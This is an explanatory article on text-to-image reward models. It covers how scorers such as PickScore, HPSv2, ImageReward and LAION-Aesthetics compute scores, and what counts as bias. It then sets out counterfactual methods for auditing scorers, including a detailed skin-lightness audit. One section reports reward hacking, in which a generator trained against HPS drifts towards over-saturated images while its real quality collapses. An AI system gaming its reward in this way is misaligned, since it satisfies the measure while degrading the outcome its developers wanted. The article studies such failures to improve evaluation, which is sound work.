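# Systematic biases in text-to-image reward models

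## What image reward models compute and what counts as a bias

A text-to-image reward model, or scorer, is a program that takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and returns one number. A higher number should mean a better image. Most scorers start from a backbone, a neural network already trained to relate images to text. Developers then often train the backbone further on records of which images people chose over others, to produce a preference scorer. Developers of image generators use scorers at almost every stage, so a systematic quirk in the scores can affect much of that work.

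Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compare two generated faces. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, made the first from a prompt for an attractive face. GPT-Image-2, a much stronger generator from 2026, made the second from a blurred copy of the first and a prompt for an unattractive face, so the two images share their structure. The first face has visible flaws, but four widely used preference scorers rated it higher: ImageReward (0.79 to 0.51), PickScore (20.52 to 20.03), HPSv2.1 (0.30 to 0.26) and MPS (9.23 to 7.55). One pair proves little about how these models behave in general, and calling the ranking a bias requires knowing what the scores measure and what the correct ranking would have been.

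### How each scorer arrives at its number

The oldest scorers in use rest on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and the other does the same for a text. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web pushed the embeddings of matching images and captions to point in similar directions, and those of mismatched ones to point apart. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings therefore measures how well a picture and a text go together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned it into a score:

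$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image and $c$ that of the text. The factor 2.5 only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines from about zero to about 0.4, and the factor stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. They designed the measure to judge captions written for a given picture. Ranking several generated images under one prompt reverses that comparison, so the original evidence of agreement with human raters does not automatically apply.

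PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's design and change its weights. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the choices of people who were generating images for themselves. Their score for prompt $p$ and image $x$ is

$$s(p, x) = T \cdot E_{\text{txt}}(p) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

where the two $E$ terms are the embeddings and $T$ is a scale factor that CLIP learned in training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, use the same product. During training they divide it by a learned temperature $\tau$, and for publication they multiply it by 100. In both models the whole prompt shrinks to a single vector before it meets the image.

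MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also starts from CLIP but adds a cross-attention layer, which compares every patch of the image with every word of the prompt and blends the word features according to the match. A mask first removes prompt words that have little to do with the aspect being judged. For aesthetics, it keeps words close in meaning to "light", "color" or "clarity". The score is $\alpha\, f_{v,t} \cdot f_t$ rather than a plain cosine, where $f_{v,t}$ is the blended feature, $f_t$ is the feature of the whole prompt and $\alpha$ is a learned scale. By changing the mask, a user can get separate scores for aesthetics, detail, alignment with the prompt and overall preference from one trained model.

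*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a different backbone, BLIP, but also combines image and text features through cross-attention. A small network then turns the result into a single score. This score is not limited to the range of a cosine similarity, and it is often negative.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor ignores the prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, describe it as a network of linear layers that maps a CLIP image embedding to a rating from 1 to 10. The non-profit LAION also tried networks with non-linear steps. Some of them predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear version because its makers liked how its rankings looked. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* stacks five linear layers, with the non-linear functions between them commented out. A stack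 of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so the score is $w \cdot v + b$, where $v$ is the image embedding, $w$ is a fixed vector and $b$ is a constant. Since the code is written for embeddings of length one, the score is a rescaled cosine between the image embedding and $w$, which is the same for every image and prompt.

Preference data play no part in VQAScore. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the prompt into a question, such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", and ask for a yes or a no. They give the question and the image to a model trained to answer questions about pictures, and take as the score the probability that it assigns to "Yes":

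$$\text{VQAScore}(x, p) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\, q(p))$$

where $q(p)$ is the question made from the prompt. Their motive was a known weakness of CLIP's text network, which tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Scoring by which words and objects are present, with little regard to how they are related, is called bag-of-words behaviour. The method has lasted: *DEPICT* (2026), a newer alignment score, still includes VQAScore's question and its probability of "Yes" as one term.

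*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) combines a large vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, with preference data. Qwen2-VL processes the image and prompt together, and a small network converts its features into a score. The score is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ rather than a single value. The spread represents uncertainty when two images are hard to rank.

| Scorer | Backbone | Uses the prompt | Fitted to | Published values |
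|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | yes | matching captions | roughly 0 to 1 |
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | choices between images | around 20 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | choices between images | around 0.27, or 27 after scaling |
| MPS | CLIP | yes | choices on four aspects | 7.55 and 9.23 for the two faces |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | rankings of images | averages from −1.24 to 0.26 for six generators |
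| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP | no | ratings from 1 to 10 | cut-offs from 4.5 to 6.5 |
| VQAScore | question-answering model | yes | answers to questions about images | 0 to 1 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | yes | choices between images | about 10.6 on average for the generator Kolors |

### Why only differences under one prompt carry meaning

Preference scorers learn from pairs. A person sees images $A$ and $B$, both made for prompt $p$, and picks one. The model assigns each image a score and converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability of the choice:

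$$P(A \succ B \mid p) = \sigma\big(s(p, A) - s(p, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - s(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Xu and colleagues write the loss in this form. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS use a softmax over the two scores, which for two images is the same formula. PickScore and MPS also learn from ties, which pull the two scores together. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues average the sigmoid over the two bell curves, and a wide spread moves the predicted probability towards one half.

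The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding any quantity $g(p)$ that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. The same cancellation occurs in an early ancestor of these models, a linear model that OpenAI's researchers fitted to 15,000 comparisons between images for an appendix to *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on the generator DALL·E 2. They fitted it by logistic regression, with the difference between the two image embeddings as the only input.

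On the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, DALL·E 2 averages 27.34 on animation prompts and 26.54 on concept-art prompts. This gap does not show that DALL·E 2 is better at animation, because the prompts differ. Comparing two generators on the same prompts is fair, because whatever the scorer adds for a prompt, it adds to both generators' scores.

Within one prompt, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person picks $A$. Suppose that the two faces in the opening example were scored under one caption, and that the published values are on the scale used in training. ImageReward's gap of 0.28 then corresponds to a 57% chance that a person picks the Stable Diffusion face, PickScore's gap of 0.49 to 62%, and MPS's gap of 1.68 to 84%. Raw gaps from different scorers are not comparable, however, because they can be on different scales. HPSv2.1's gap of 0.04 is the smallest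 of the four, but it is a bare cosine difference and must be divided by $\tau$ to return it to the training scale. With $\tau$ at 0.01, which matches the published factor of 100, the gap becomes 4 and the predicted chance about 98%.

This argument applies to models trained on pairs. LAION-Aesthetics has a nominally absolute scale and VQAScore returns a probability, so a single value from either has some meaning by itself. Even these values need caution when compared across subjects. When Ma and colleagues filtered photographs with an aesthetic predictor, they kept the top tenth within each category because some categories, such as products, score lower overall.

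### What people do with the scores

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses of scorers in developing image generators, which fall into four groups. One is filtering training data. LAION filtered its collection of 5.86 billion images to those with a predicted rating of at least 4.5, which left about 1.2 billion with English captions; a cut-off of 6.5 leaves about 625,000. Taylor and colleagues report that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the filtered set. The photographs that Ma and colleagues filtered went into the training data of HPSv3, itself a scorer, so one scorer's biases can pass to another.

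Scorers are also used in best-of-n selection, where a system generates *n* images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred PickScore's selections to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to an aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. But selection uses only the order of the scores, not the preference probabilities they imply. If 60% of people favour one kind of image, a perfectly fitted scorer will rate it about 0.41 higher, and a system that always takes the higher score will pick that kind every time.

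Researchers rank generators by the average score of their images. In a test by Xu and colleagues, ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human annotators did, while CLIP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human one. Six generators is a small sample, and a reward model can rank generators correctly overall while making large errors on particular kinds of image. Developers also train generators to produce images with higher scores, either by passing the gradient of the score back into the generator or by reinforcement learning.

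### Three senses of bias

Reward models often disagree with people, and people also disagree with one another. On Wu and colleagues' test images, two annotators agreed on 78.1% of pairs, and HPSv2 matched the human choices on 83.3%. A reward model is biased when its scores move in a consistent direction with some identifiable feature of the image or prompt, which an error rate alone doesn't show. Whether that movement is a fault depends on the standard of comparison, and writers on reward models use at least three.

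**Prediction bias** is a departure from what people judge for that prompt. Let $h_p(A, B)$ be the share of people who choose image $A$ over image $B$ under prompt $p$. Take many pairs in which $A$ has the feature and $B$ lacks it, and average the quantity

$$\sigma\big(s(p, A) - s(p, B)\big) - h_p(A, B)$$

If the average is clearly above zero, the scorer overvalues the feature. Whether a scorer is biased depends on the prompt as much as the image. If the caption for the two faces asked for an unattractive person, and most people would then choose the GPT-Image-2 picture, all four scorers would be wrong in this sense. If the caption only asked for a face, people might choose the picture that the scorers rate higher.

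**Purpose bias** is a departure from what the scorer's makers say it measures. CLIPScore and VQAScore are meant to measure whether image and text match, so their scores should not change when an edit makes a picture prettier without changing what it shows, even if people prefer the result. The same edit may legitimately raise the LAION-Aesthetics score, which is meant to measure visual appeal. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favored a more beautiful image over one more faithful to the prompt. That would be a bias in a measure of faithfulness, but PickScore is meant to predict users' choices, and users may have the same preference. Abdel Magid and colleagues apply a standard of this kind when they treat reward models as proxies for image quality and test whether gender or race shifts the score.

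*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models meant to recognize good images do so. The test used 202 pairs of images made for the same prompt, in which one image had structural defects, such as distorted objects, and the other had none. HPS scored the image without defects higher in 108 pairs, ImageReward in 133 and the LAION-Aesthetics model in 84. Random choice would give 101 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. HPS therefore seems unable to detect the defects, while the aesthetic model tended to prefer the defective images. The defects themselves may not explain that preference, because the two images in a pair could differ in other ways too.

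**Copied taste** occurs when a scorer correctly predicts what people prefer, but the preference itself is the problem. Mannering and colleagues found that people ranked more attractive faces higher even when the instructions asked about image quality. A scorer that reproduces this habit will pass any test of how well it predicts people's rankings. Someone may still object, for example, that a ranking of generators should not reward good looks, but accuracy figures cannot settle what scores ought to reward. More judgments from the same sort of annotators should shrink a prediction bias, but they will reinforce a copied taste.

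One result can fall under more than one heading. If people do prefer the flawed but attractive face, the four scorers have reproduced a human preference. ImageReward's scores have also departed from their intended purpose, since its annotators were supposed to judge alignment, fidelity and harmlessness.

### Failures that appear only under optimization

All three senses concern images that already exist. Reward hacking, as Hong and colleagues define it, occurs instead when optimizing an imperfect stand-in for a goal makes results worse by the goal itself. They trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPS as its only reward. Its images drifted towards vivid, over-saturated colours, and its results on the evaluation measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps.

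Such a drift suggests that the scorer rewards saturated colour, but does not establish it alone, because the outcome also depends on the generator, the training method and the number of steps. Training can also produce strange images that no ordinary user would submit for scoring. To test this, an auditor has to score existing images that differ in saturation. Abdel Magid and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence. In one part of their study they optimize images against a scorer and observe what changes, and in the other they score fixed sets of matched images.

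Some failures do not correspond to any error in scoring single images. For example, a generator may lose diversity and produce nearly the same picture for every request, even though each copy may deserve its high score. Best-of-n selection is a borderline case. It favours high scores, but it can only choose among images the generator has already made, so the scorer's ranking alone determines the result for a given batch.

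## Designing a test: change one feature and compare the scores

To find out whether a scorer rewards a feature, an auditor changes only that feature and compares the scores. Hiring experiments use the same design. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes one by Moss-Racusin and colleagues, in which faculty members judged identical résumés for a lab manager's job under the name John or Jennifer. They favoured John, and the name explains the gap because nothing else in the résumés differed. The equivalent for a scorer is a counterfactual pair, which is two images or two prompts meant to differ in only one feature.

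It is tempting to skip the pairs, sort a large pile of images by the feature and compare the average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this fails, using reward models for text. Suppose that the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment but dislikes typos will then score the positive reviews higher, and collecting more reviews of the same kind will not remove the gap. The quantity an auditor wants is the average treatment effect:

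$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward, $Y(1)$ is a response with the feature and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it. For an image scorer, $Y$ is the image. Each image exists in only one version, so the tester has to make or find the other, which is the main difficulty.

### The steps of a test

The auditor first has to name the feature precisely enough to measure it. "More colourful" could mean stronger saturation or a wider range of hues, and the two definitions call for different edits. For skin lightness, Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, uses a scale from dermatology, the individual typology angle:

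$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

$L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is the position between blue and yellow in the CIELAB colour system. A larger angle means lighter skin. (This Xu is not the Xu who led the work on ImageReward.)

The next step is to make the image pairs, and then to choose a prompt that stays the same for both images in a pair. Xu used "a photo" for every scorer that takes a prompt. A neutral prompt keeps faithfulness out of the test. If the prompt specified pale skin, darkening the skin would also make the image a worse match. Few users write such bare prompts, though, and a scorer may behave differently with realistic ones. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated their test of facial features with an empty caption, a caption naming the edited feature and a caption from a language model, and the size of the effect depended on the caption.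 *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the image fixed and scores it under a correct and an incorrect prompt, to test how well a scorer reads the prompt.

For each pair $i$, the auditor computes the paired score difference, with $x_i$ as the original image and $x_i'$ as the edited one:

$$\Delta_i = s(p, x_i') - s(p, x_i)$$

Anything the original image contributes to both scores, such as a pleasant composition, largely cancels out. The average of $\Delta_i$ over many pairs estimates the effect of the edit. Its margin of error should be based on the number of original images, because seven edited versions of one face are not independent. Xu ran into this problem in a side study of 311 video frames showing 62 athletes. When he treated the frames as independent, PickScore and ImageReward appeared to respond to body shape.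 When he averaged the frames for each athlete, neither effect was still statistically significant.

### Making the size of an effect readable

A difference of 0.03 may be large for HPSv2 and tiny for PickScore, so the differences need a common unit. Researchers usually divide each difference by the standard deviation of the scorer's scores on comparable images. Abdel Magid and colleagues rescale all scores to mean zero and standard deviation one within each dataset and scorer. Reber and colleagues report standardized mean differences, which serve the same purpose.

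A standardized effect also gives an idea of what happens in selection. As an illustration, suppose that two images compete under one prompt, that their scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and that the feature adds 0.5 standard deviations to one of them. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the image with the feature wins with probability

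$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Without the feature's help it would win half the time. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, as might happen with two versions of nearly the same picture, the difference has a much smaller spread and the probability rises to about 0.87. A small bias can therefore decide most contests between similar candidates.

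A test usually needs edits of several strengths, because an average score difference can hide how the score changes with the strength of the edit. A dose-response curve shows this by plotting the paired score difference against edit strength. If a scorer gives darker images higher scores, the curve falls steadily from the dark end to the light end. If it penalizes any change to the photograph, the curve peaks at the original and drops on both sides. A straight line fitted to a peaked curve is misleading, because its slope depends on whether the auditor tested more dark versions or more light ones.

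Xu summarizes the curve with two numbers. The fidelity index measures the penalty on both sides of the original, and the asymmetry measures the preference for one side over the other. Written in their simplest form for edits of strength $+d$ and $-d$, they are

$$F = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar\Delta(+d) + \bar\Delta(-d)\big], \qquad A = \bar\Delta(+d) - \bar\Delta(-d)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average paired score difference. A scorer that only dislikes alteration has a positive $F$ and an $A$ near zero. If positive doses lighten the skin, a negative $A$ means that darker versions score higher. "Fidelity" here means closeness to the unedited image and has nothing to do with faithfulness to the prompt.

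### Four sources of pairs

| Source | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel edits | every pixel outside the edited region | artefacts of the edit, such as clipped colours or stretched shapes |
| Generative edits | roughly the scene and the subject | unrelated attributes, the background, the general look |
| Ready-made matched sets | the described scene, pose or occupation | details such as earrings, facial hair and background |
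| Large existing collections | only what the auditor measures and adjusts for | anything that tends to accompany the feature |

Pixel edits apply a fixed formula to an image, such as adding 10 units of lightness to a region. They give the tightest control and set the exact size of the change, but they work only for features that a formula can change. Lightening the skin in a photograph does not alter hair texture or face shape, so the test measures the effect of skin lightness, not of race.

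Generative edits use an image model to make changes that no simple formula can, such as making a face look older. Mannering and colleagues used them to vary 40 facial attributes, at random strengths, in 100 face images. However, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text-guided edits often alter unrelated attributes and heavily change the background. In an example from *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an editor that turned young faces into old ones put dark patches on some women's chins, because age and beards go together in pictures of men. If a scorer then gave the older women lower scores, nobody could tell whether age or the patches caused the drop.

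Auditors who use matched sets of images don't have to edit the images themselves. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three such sets to compare people of different races and genders, and they acknowledge that the images are not strict counterfactuals.

Large collections, such as the captioned web images that Taylor and colleagues scored with LAION-Aesthetics, contain real pictures with no editing artefacts. Researchers can use them to see which images a filter would keep in practice, but can rarely tell why. For example, in Xu's photographs of athletes, LAION-Aesthetics scores averaged by person fell by 0.067 for each unit of a body-shape measure. Adjusting for height, sex and sport changed the slope to −0.024, with a confidence interval that included zero. Build and sport were closely linked because many of the muscular athletes were weightlifters, and weightlifting pictures differ from other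 sports pictures in more than the athlete's build.

### Controls for the side effects of editing

The simplest way to control for the editor's effect on an image is to run the original through the editor too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a set of test images built this way. The image model that made the edited pictures also reproduced the unedited ones, with instructions to keep the scene as it was, so both kinds share that model's look.

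Reber and colleagues go a step further and edit twice. In their work a language model rewrites a text to remove the feature and then rewrites the result to put it back. The auditor ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. For an image $x$ that has the feature, the same idea gives

$$\delta = s\big(p, E_{\text{on}}(E_{\text{off}}(x))\big) - s\big(p, E_{\text{off}}(x)\big)$$

where $E_{\text{off}}$ removes the feature and $E_{\text{on}}$ restores it. To check the method, they took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A first letter should not affect the reward, but the language model corrected typos while changing it. One review scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after the rewrite and −5.6 after the second rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives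 the right answer, zero. Over the whole set, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero as the typos became more frequent, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

The proof that double rewriting works requires that the editor's side effects not depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature. The chin patches would probably break the first assumption, since they appear when the editor adds age and have no obvious counterpart when it removes age. In text, a corrected typo stays corrected after a second rewrite, but an image may lose a little sharpness with each edit, which would put the twice-edited version at a disadvantage. Reber and colleagues tested only text, so an auditor of images should first check that two edits do no more damage than one.

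Another safeguard is to test both directions on different items. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also works with text, starts with a high-scoring response, a low-scoring response and a guess about what explains the gap. It adds the suspected feature to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one, and treats the guess as well supported only if the low score rises and the high score falls. For guesses by the language model GPT-4o about one reward model, adding the feature worked in 46% of cases and removing it in 44%, but both worked in only 36%. About a fifth of the guesses that a one-way test would have accepted therefore failed in the other direction.

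When an edit has a measurable side effect, an auditor can include it in a regression as an artefact covariate. Xu's version is

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta\, a_{ij} + \gamma\, r_{ij}$$

for version $j$ of base image $i$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything particular to the base image, $a_{ij}$ is the measured feature and $r_{ij}$ is the measured artefact, for example the share of pixels that an edit pushes outside the displayable range of colours. The coefficient $\beta$ then estimates the effect of the feature with the artefact held constant. This only works if the two vary separately.

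The remaining control is a placebo edit, which is similar in kind and strength to the real edit but leaves the audited feature unchanged. If the placebo moves the score as much as the real edit does, the effect probably comes from the editing itself rather than the feature.

### An audit of skin lightness

Xu's audit, a single-author preprint from August 2026, combines most of these steps to test LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Xu took 210 photographs from FairFace, a collection of real faces, and 54 faces from the image generator SDXL. Xu then shifted the lightness of the skin in each image by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 and +15 units of $L^*$ and blended the edges of the edited region. The often-quoted total of 1,470 real images therefore consists of seven versions of 210 faces. None of the shifts pushed skin pixels outside the displayable range, and measured skin tone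 changed in the same order as the shifts for about 98% of faces in both sets.

He also simulated best-of-4 selection and recorded how far the winning image's skin tone drifted, in degrees of ITA. The average can shift even when the scores don't depend on skin tone, for instance if the pool happens to contain more dark versions than light ones. Xu therefore subtracted the drift that came from choosing at random.

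On the synthetic faces, LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to darker skin across the whole range. The asymmetry was −0.211, and selection moved the winners 26.1 degrees towards darker skin, roughly one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On the real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, a slight preference for lighter skin, and the drift was +0.2 degrees, indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong preference that did not appear in the real photographs.

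| Scorer | Fidelity index, synthetic / real | Asymmetry, synthetic / real | Best-of-4 drift, synthetic / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.005 / +0.074† | −0.211† / +0.032† | −26.1°† / +0.2° |
| PickScore | +0.256† / +0.088† | −0.051 / −0.008 | −5.2°† / −3.2°† |
| HPSv2 | +0.0013† / −0.0008† | −0.0027† / +0.0022† | −14.3°† / +4.3°† |
| ImageReward | −0.019 / +0.012 | +0.014 / +0.016 | −0.2° / −1.3° |

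A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after Xu's correction for multiple tests. In only four of the twelve comparisons are the results for synthetic and real faces both significant and opposite in sign. These are the asymmetry of LAION-Aesthetics and all three readings for HPSv2. PickScore's fidelity index and drift shrink on real faces but keep their direction. Effects on synthetic faces may therefore not carry over to real ones, but the results don't show that they generally reverse.

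Xu treats HPSv2's changes in score as negligible because the raw numbers are so small, but raw scores are not standardized across models. Mannering and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.009 and 0.022 for the closely related HPSv2.1, among images that one generator made for one prompt. Measured against those figures, HPSv2's asymmetries of about 0.002 to 0.003 are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. If Xu used the unscaled version of HPSv2, a gap of 0.0022 corresponds, on the scale used in training, to a 55% predicted chance of being chosen, while PickScore's numerically larger index of 0.088 corresponds to 52%. This makes HPSv2's drift of 14.3 degrees on synthetic faces less puzzling.

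It is still unclear why the results differ between real and synthetic faces. Xu's explanation is that SDXL changes lighting and other details when it draws different skin tones. Those changes could well distort a comparison between different generated faces, but the asymmetry comes from comparing seven versions of the same face, in which those details are identical. SDXL's faces may also start out brighter than the scorer's optimum, so that darkening them raises their scores. The synthetic set is also small. Its 54 faces come from three scenes and three random seeds, with each combination drawn in six skin tones, so they are probably less independent than the confidence intervals assume.

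#### Moving the edit off the skin

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave their highest scores near the unedited photograph. This could reflect something about skin, or the models could give lower scores to altered images in general. Xu tested this with a placebo edit that applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. On the image he checked, the measured skin tone barely moved, from −71.9 degrees to between −72.8 and −71.6. The penalty for the placebo edit was 0.81 times the penalty for the skin edit for LAION-Aesthetics (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, so Xu could not distinguish the two penalties for either model.

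That is good evidence that the penalty does not depend on editing skin in particular, but weaker evidence for a general preference for unaltered images, because shifting only the skin or only the background creates a mismatch between the face and its surroundings, and a scorer may penalize inconsistent lighting. Xu also blurred whole images and rotated their hues, and some scorers gave the altered images higher scores. He therefore restricts the term "fidelity preference" to LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, and notes that even for those two the penalty depends heavily on the type of edit.

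He ran the placebo only on the real faces, but the large preference for darker skin appeared on the synthetic ones. Shifting the backgrounds of those 54 images would have shown whether the preference had anything to do with skin.

#### Many tests, some false alarms

An audit with several scorers, features and readings soon contains dozens of significance tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests of effects that do not exist would still produce about 1.8 positive results on average. Xu used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

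$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported findings below 5%. Of Xu's 36 main tests, 22 were significant before the correction and 20 after.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help if the auditor picks the most striking comparison first and ignores the rest. FairFace labels seven population groups, which makes 21 possible pairs. For LAION-Aesthetics, the pair that differed most in asymmetry was East Asian and Indian faces, with a p-value of 0.014. Xu then shuffled the group labels many times and checked how often chance alone produced an equally wide spread between the highest and lowest group. The p-value for this test is 0.155 in his table and 0.422 in his text, and neither is close to significance. Only HPSv2's responses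 differed reliably between groups. With 30 faces in each group, the test could easily have missed modest differences for the other scorers.

### Why the body-shape test failed

Xu tried the same approach on body width, stretching or squeezing the torso in 54 synthetic full-body images to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original width. Three of the four scorers again preferred the original, with no significant lean towards thinner or wider bodies. This result does not show that they have no preference about body shape.

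But any change to the width also distorts the picture, and the distortion grows in both directions from the original, just as the penalty does. Xu controlled for the amount of distortion. More distortion went with lower scores for all four scorers, and after this adjustment only PickScore still showed an effect of width. Within each set of seven versions, the scores correlated at −0.396 with distortion and +0.004 with measured width.

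The second correlation deserves little weight because the measure of width did not work. The amount by which Xu stretched each torso explained only 2% of the variation in measured width. For skin lightness, the corresponding figures were 79% on real faces and 88% on synthetic ones. With a measure this poor, even a scorer with a strong preference about body width could produce a correlation near zero, so the test cannot show whether the scorers have such a preference.

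From the contrast between skin and bodies Xu draws three conditions for auditing a feature with pixel edits:

1. The edit can change the feature while the composition, pose and background stay fixed.
2. The edit is reversible and leaves no artefact that rises and falls with the feature.
3. A continuous measure of the feature exists, and it follows the known strength of the edit.

Skin lightness meets all three conditions, while body width meets none. The third condition is easy to check before any scoring because it needs only the edited images and the measuring tool. Other methods may still work for a feature that fails the conditions. For body shape, Xu suggests photographing people of different builds in the same clothes and pose with a fixed camera. This removes the distortion, but it means comparing different people.

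### Comparing the scorer with people

A reliable change in score shows what the scorer responds to. To tell whether that response is a prediction bias, we also need to know which of the two images people would choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in an audit of reward models for text. The audit used the double rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, jargon or list formatting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair.

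Two measures summarize the results. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer with more of the feature higher:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0)$$

The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0) - \mathbb{1}(H_i)\big|$$

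$H_i$ means that most people preferred the answer with more of the feature, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A reward model's skew rate should match the human skew rate on the same pairs. Reward models strongly favoured answers formatted as lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for jargon, they disagreed on more than half.

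Matching the human skew rate is not sufficient either. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and $b$ the share in which only people do. Then

$$\text{Skew} - \text{HumanSkew} = a - b, \qquad \text{Miscal} = a + b$$

For flattering answers, the reward models' skew was similar to the human one, so $a$ and $b$ were nearly equal. But the miscalibration rate was 40.6%, so the models erred in each direction on roughly a fifth of the pairs. The difference $a - b$ measures bias, meaning a consistent lean towards the feature. The sum $a + b$ also includes unsystematic errors and noise in the human votes, so it will not reach zero even for an excellent scorer. An auditor could get a realistic floor by running the same comparison on placebo pairs.

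The same method works for images. Researchers can show people the original and edited pictures under the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Xu did not collect such judgments. People may well prefer the original photograph to one in which the skin of a face is 15 units lighter than the lighting allows, in which case PickScore's penalty would accurately predict human choice.

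## Testing how much of the prompt the scorer reads

"A red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" contain the same words but describe different pictures. To tell them apart, a scorer has to bind each colour to the right object and each object to the right place. A pure bag-of-words scorer would treat the two prompts as identical, and CLIP comes close to this behaviour. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS all start from CLIP, so an auditor needs to know how much of this weakness they inherit.

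### Why matching captions does not teach binding

CLIP learned from batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. For each image $x_i$, the training task was to pick its own caption $c_i$ out of the batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(x_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_i, c_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine between the two embeddings and $\tau$ is a learned temperature. A second term covers the reverse task, picking the right image for each caption.

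The wrong captions in a batch come from unrelated web pages. If the picture shows a red cube on a blue sphere, the alternatives may describe a wedding, a dog and a used car, and a network that detects only which words occur will pick correctly. It fails only when the batch also contains a caption with the same words in a different order. It gives both captions the same score, so the loss for that image is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If that happened in one batch in a thousand, it would add about 0.0007 to the average loss, so training would do very little to teach the network word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) cites earlier work in which a bag-of-words signal was enough to train strong image recognition models.

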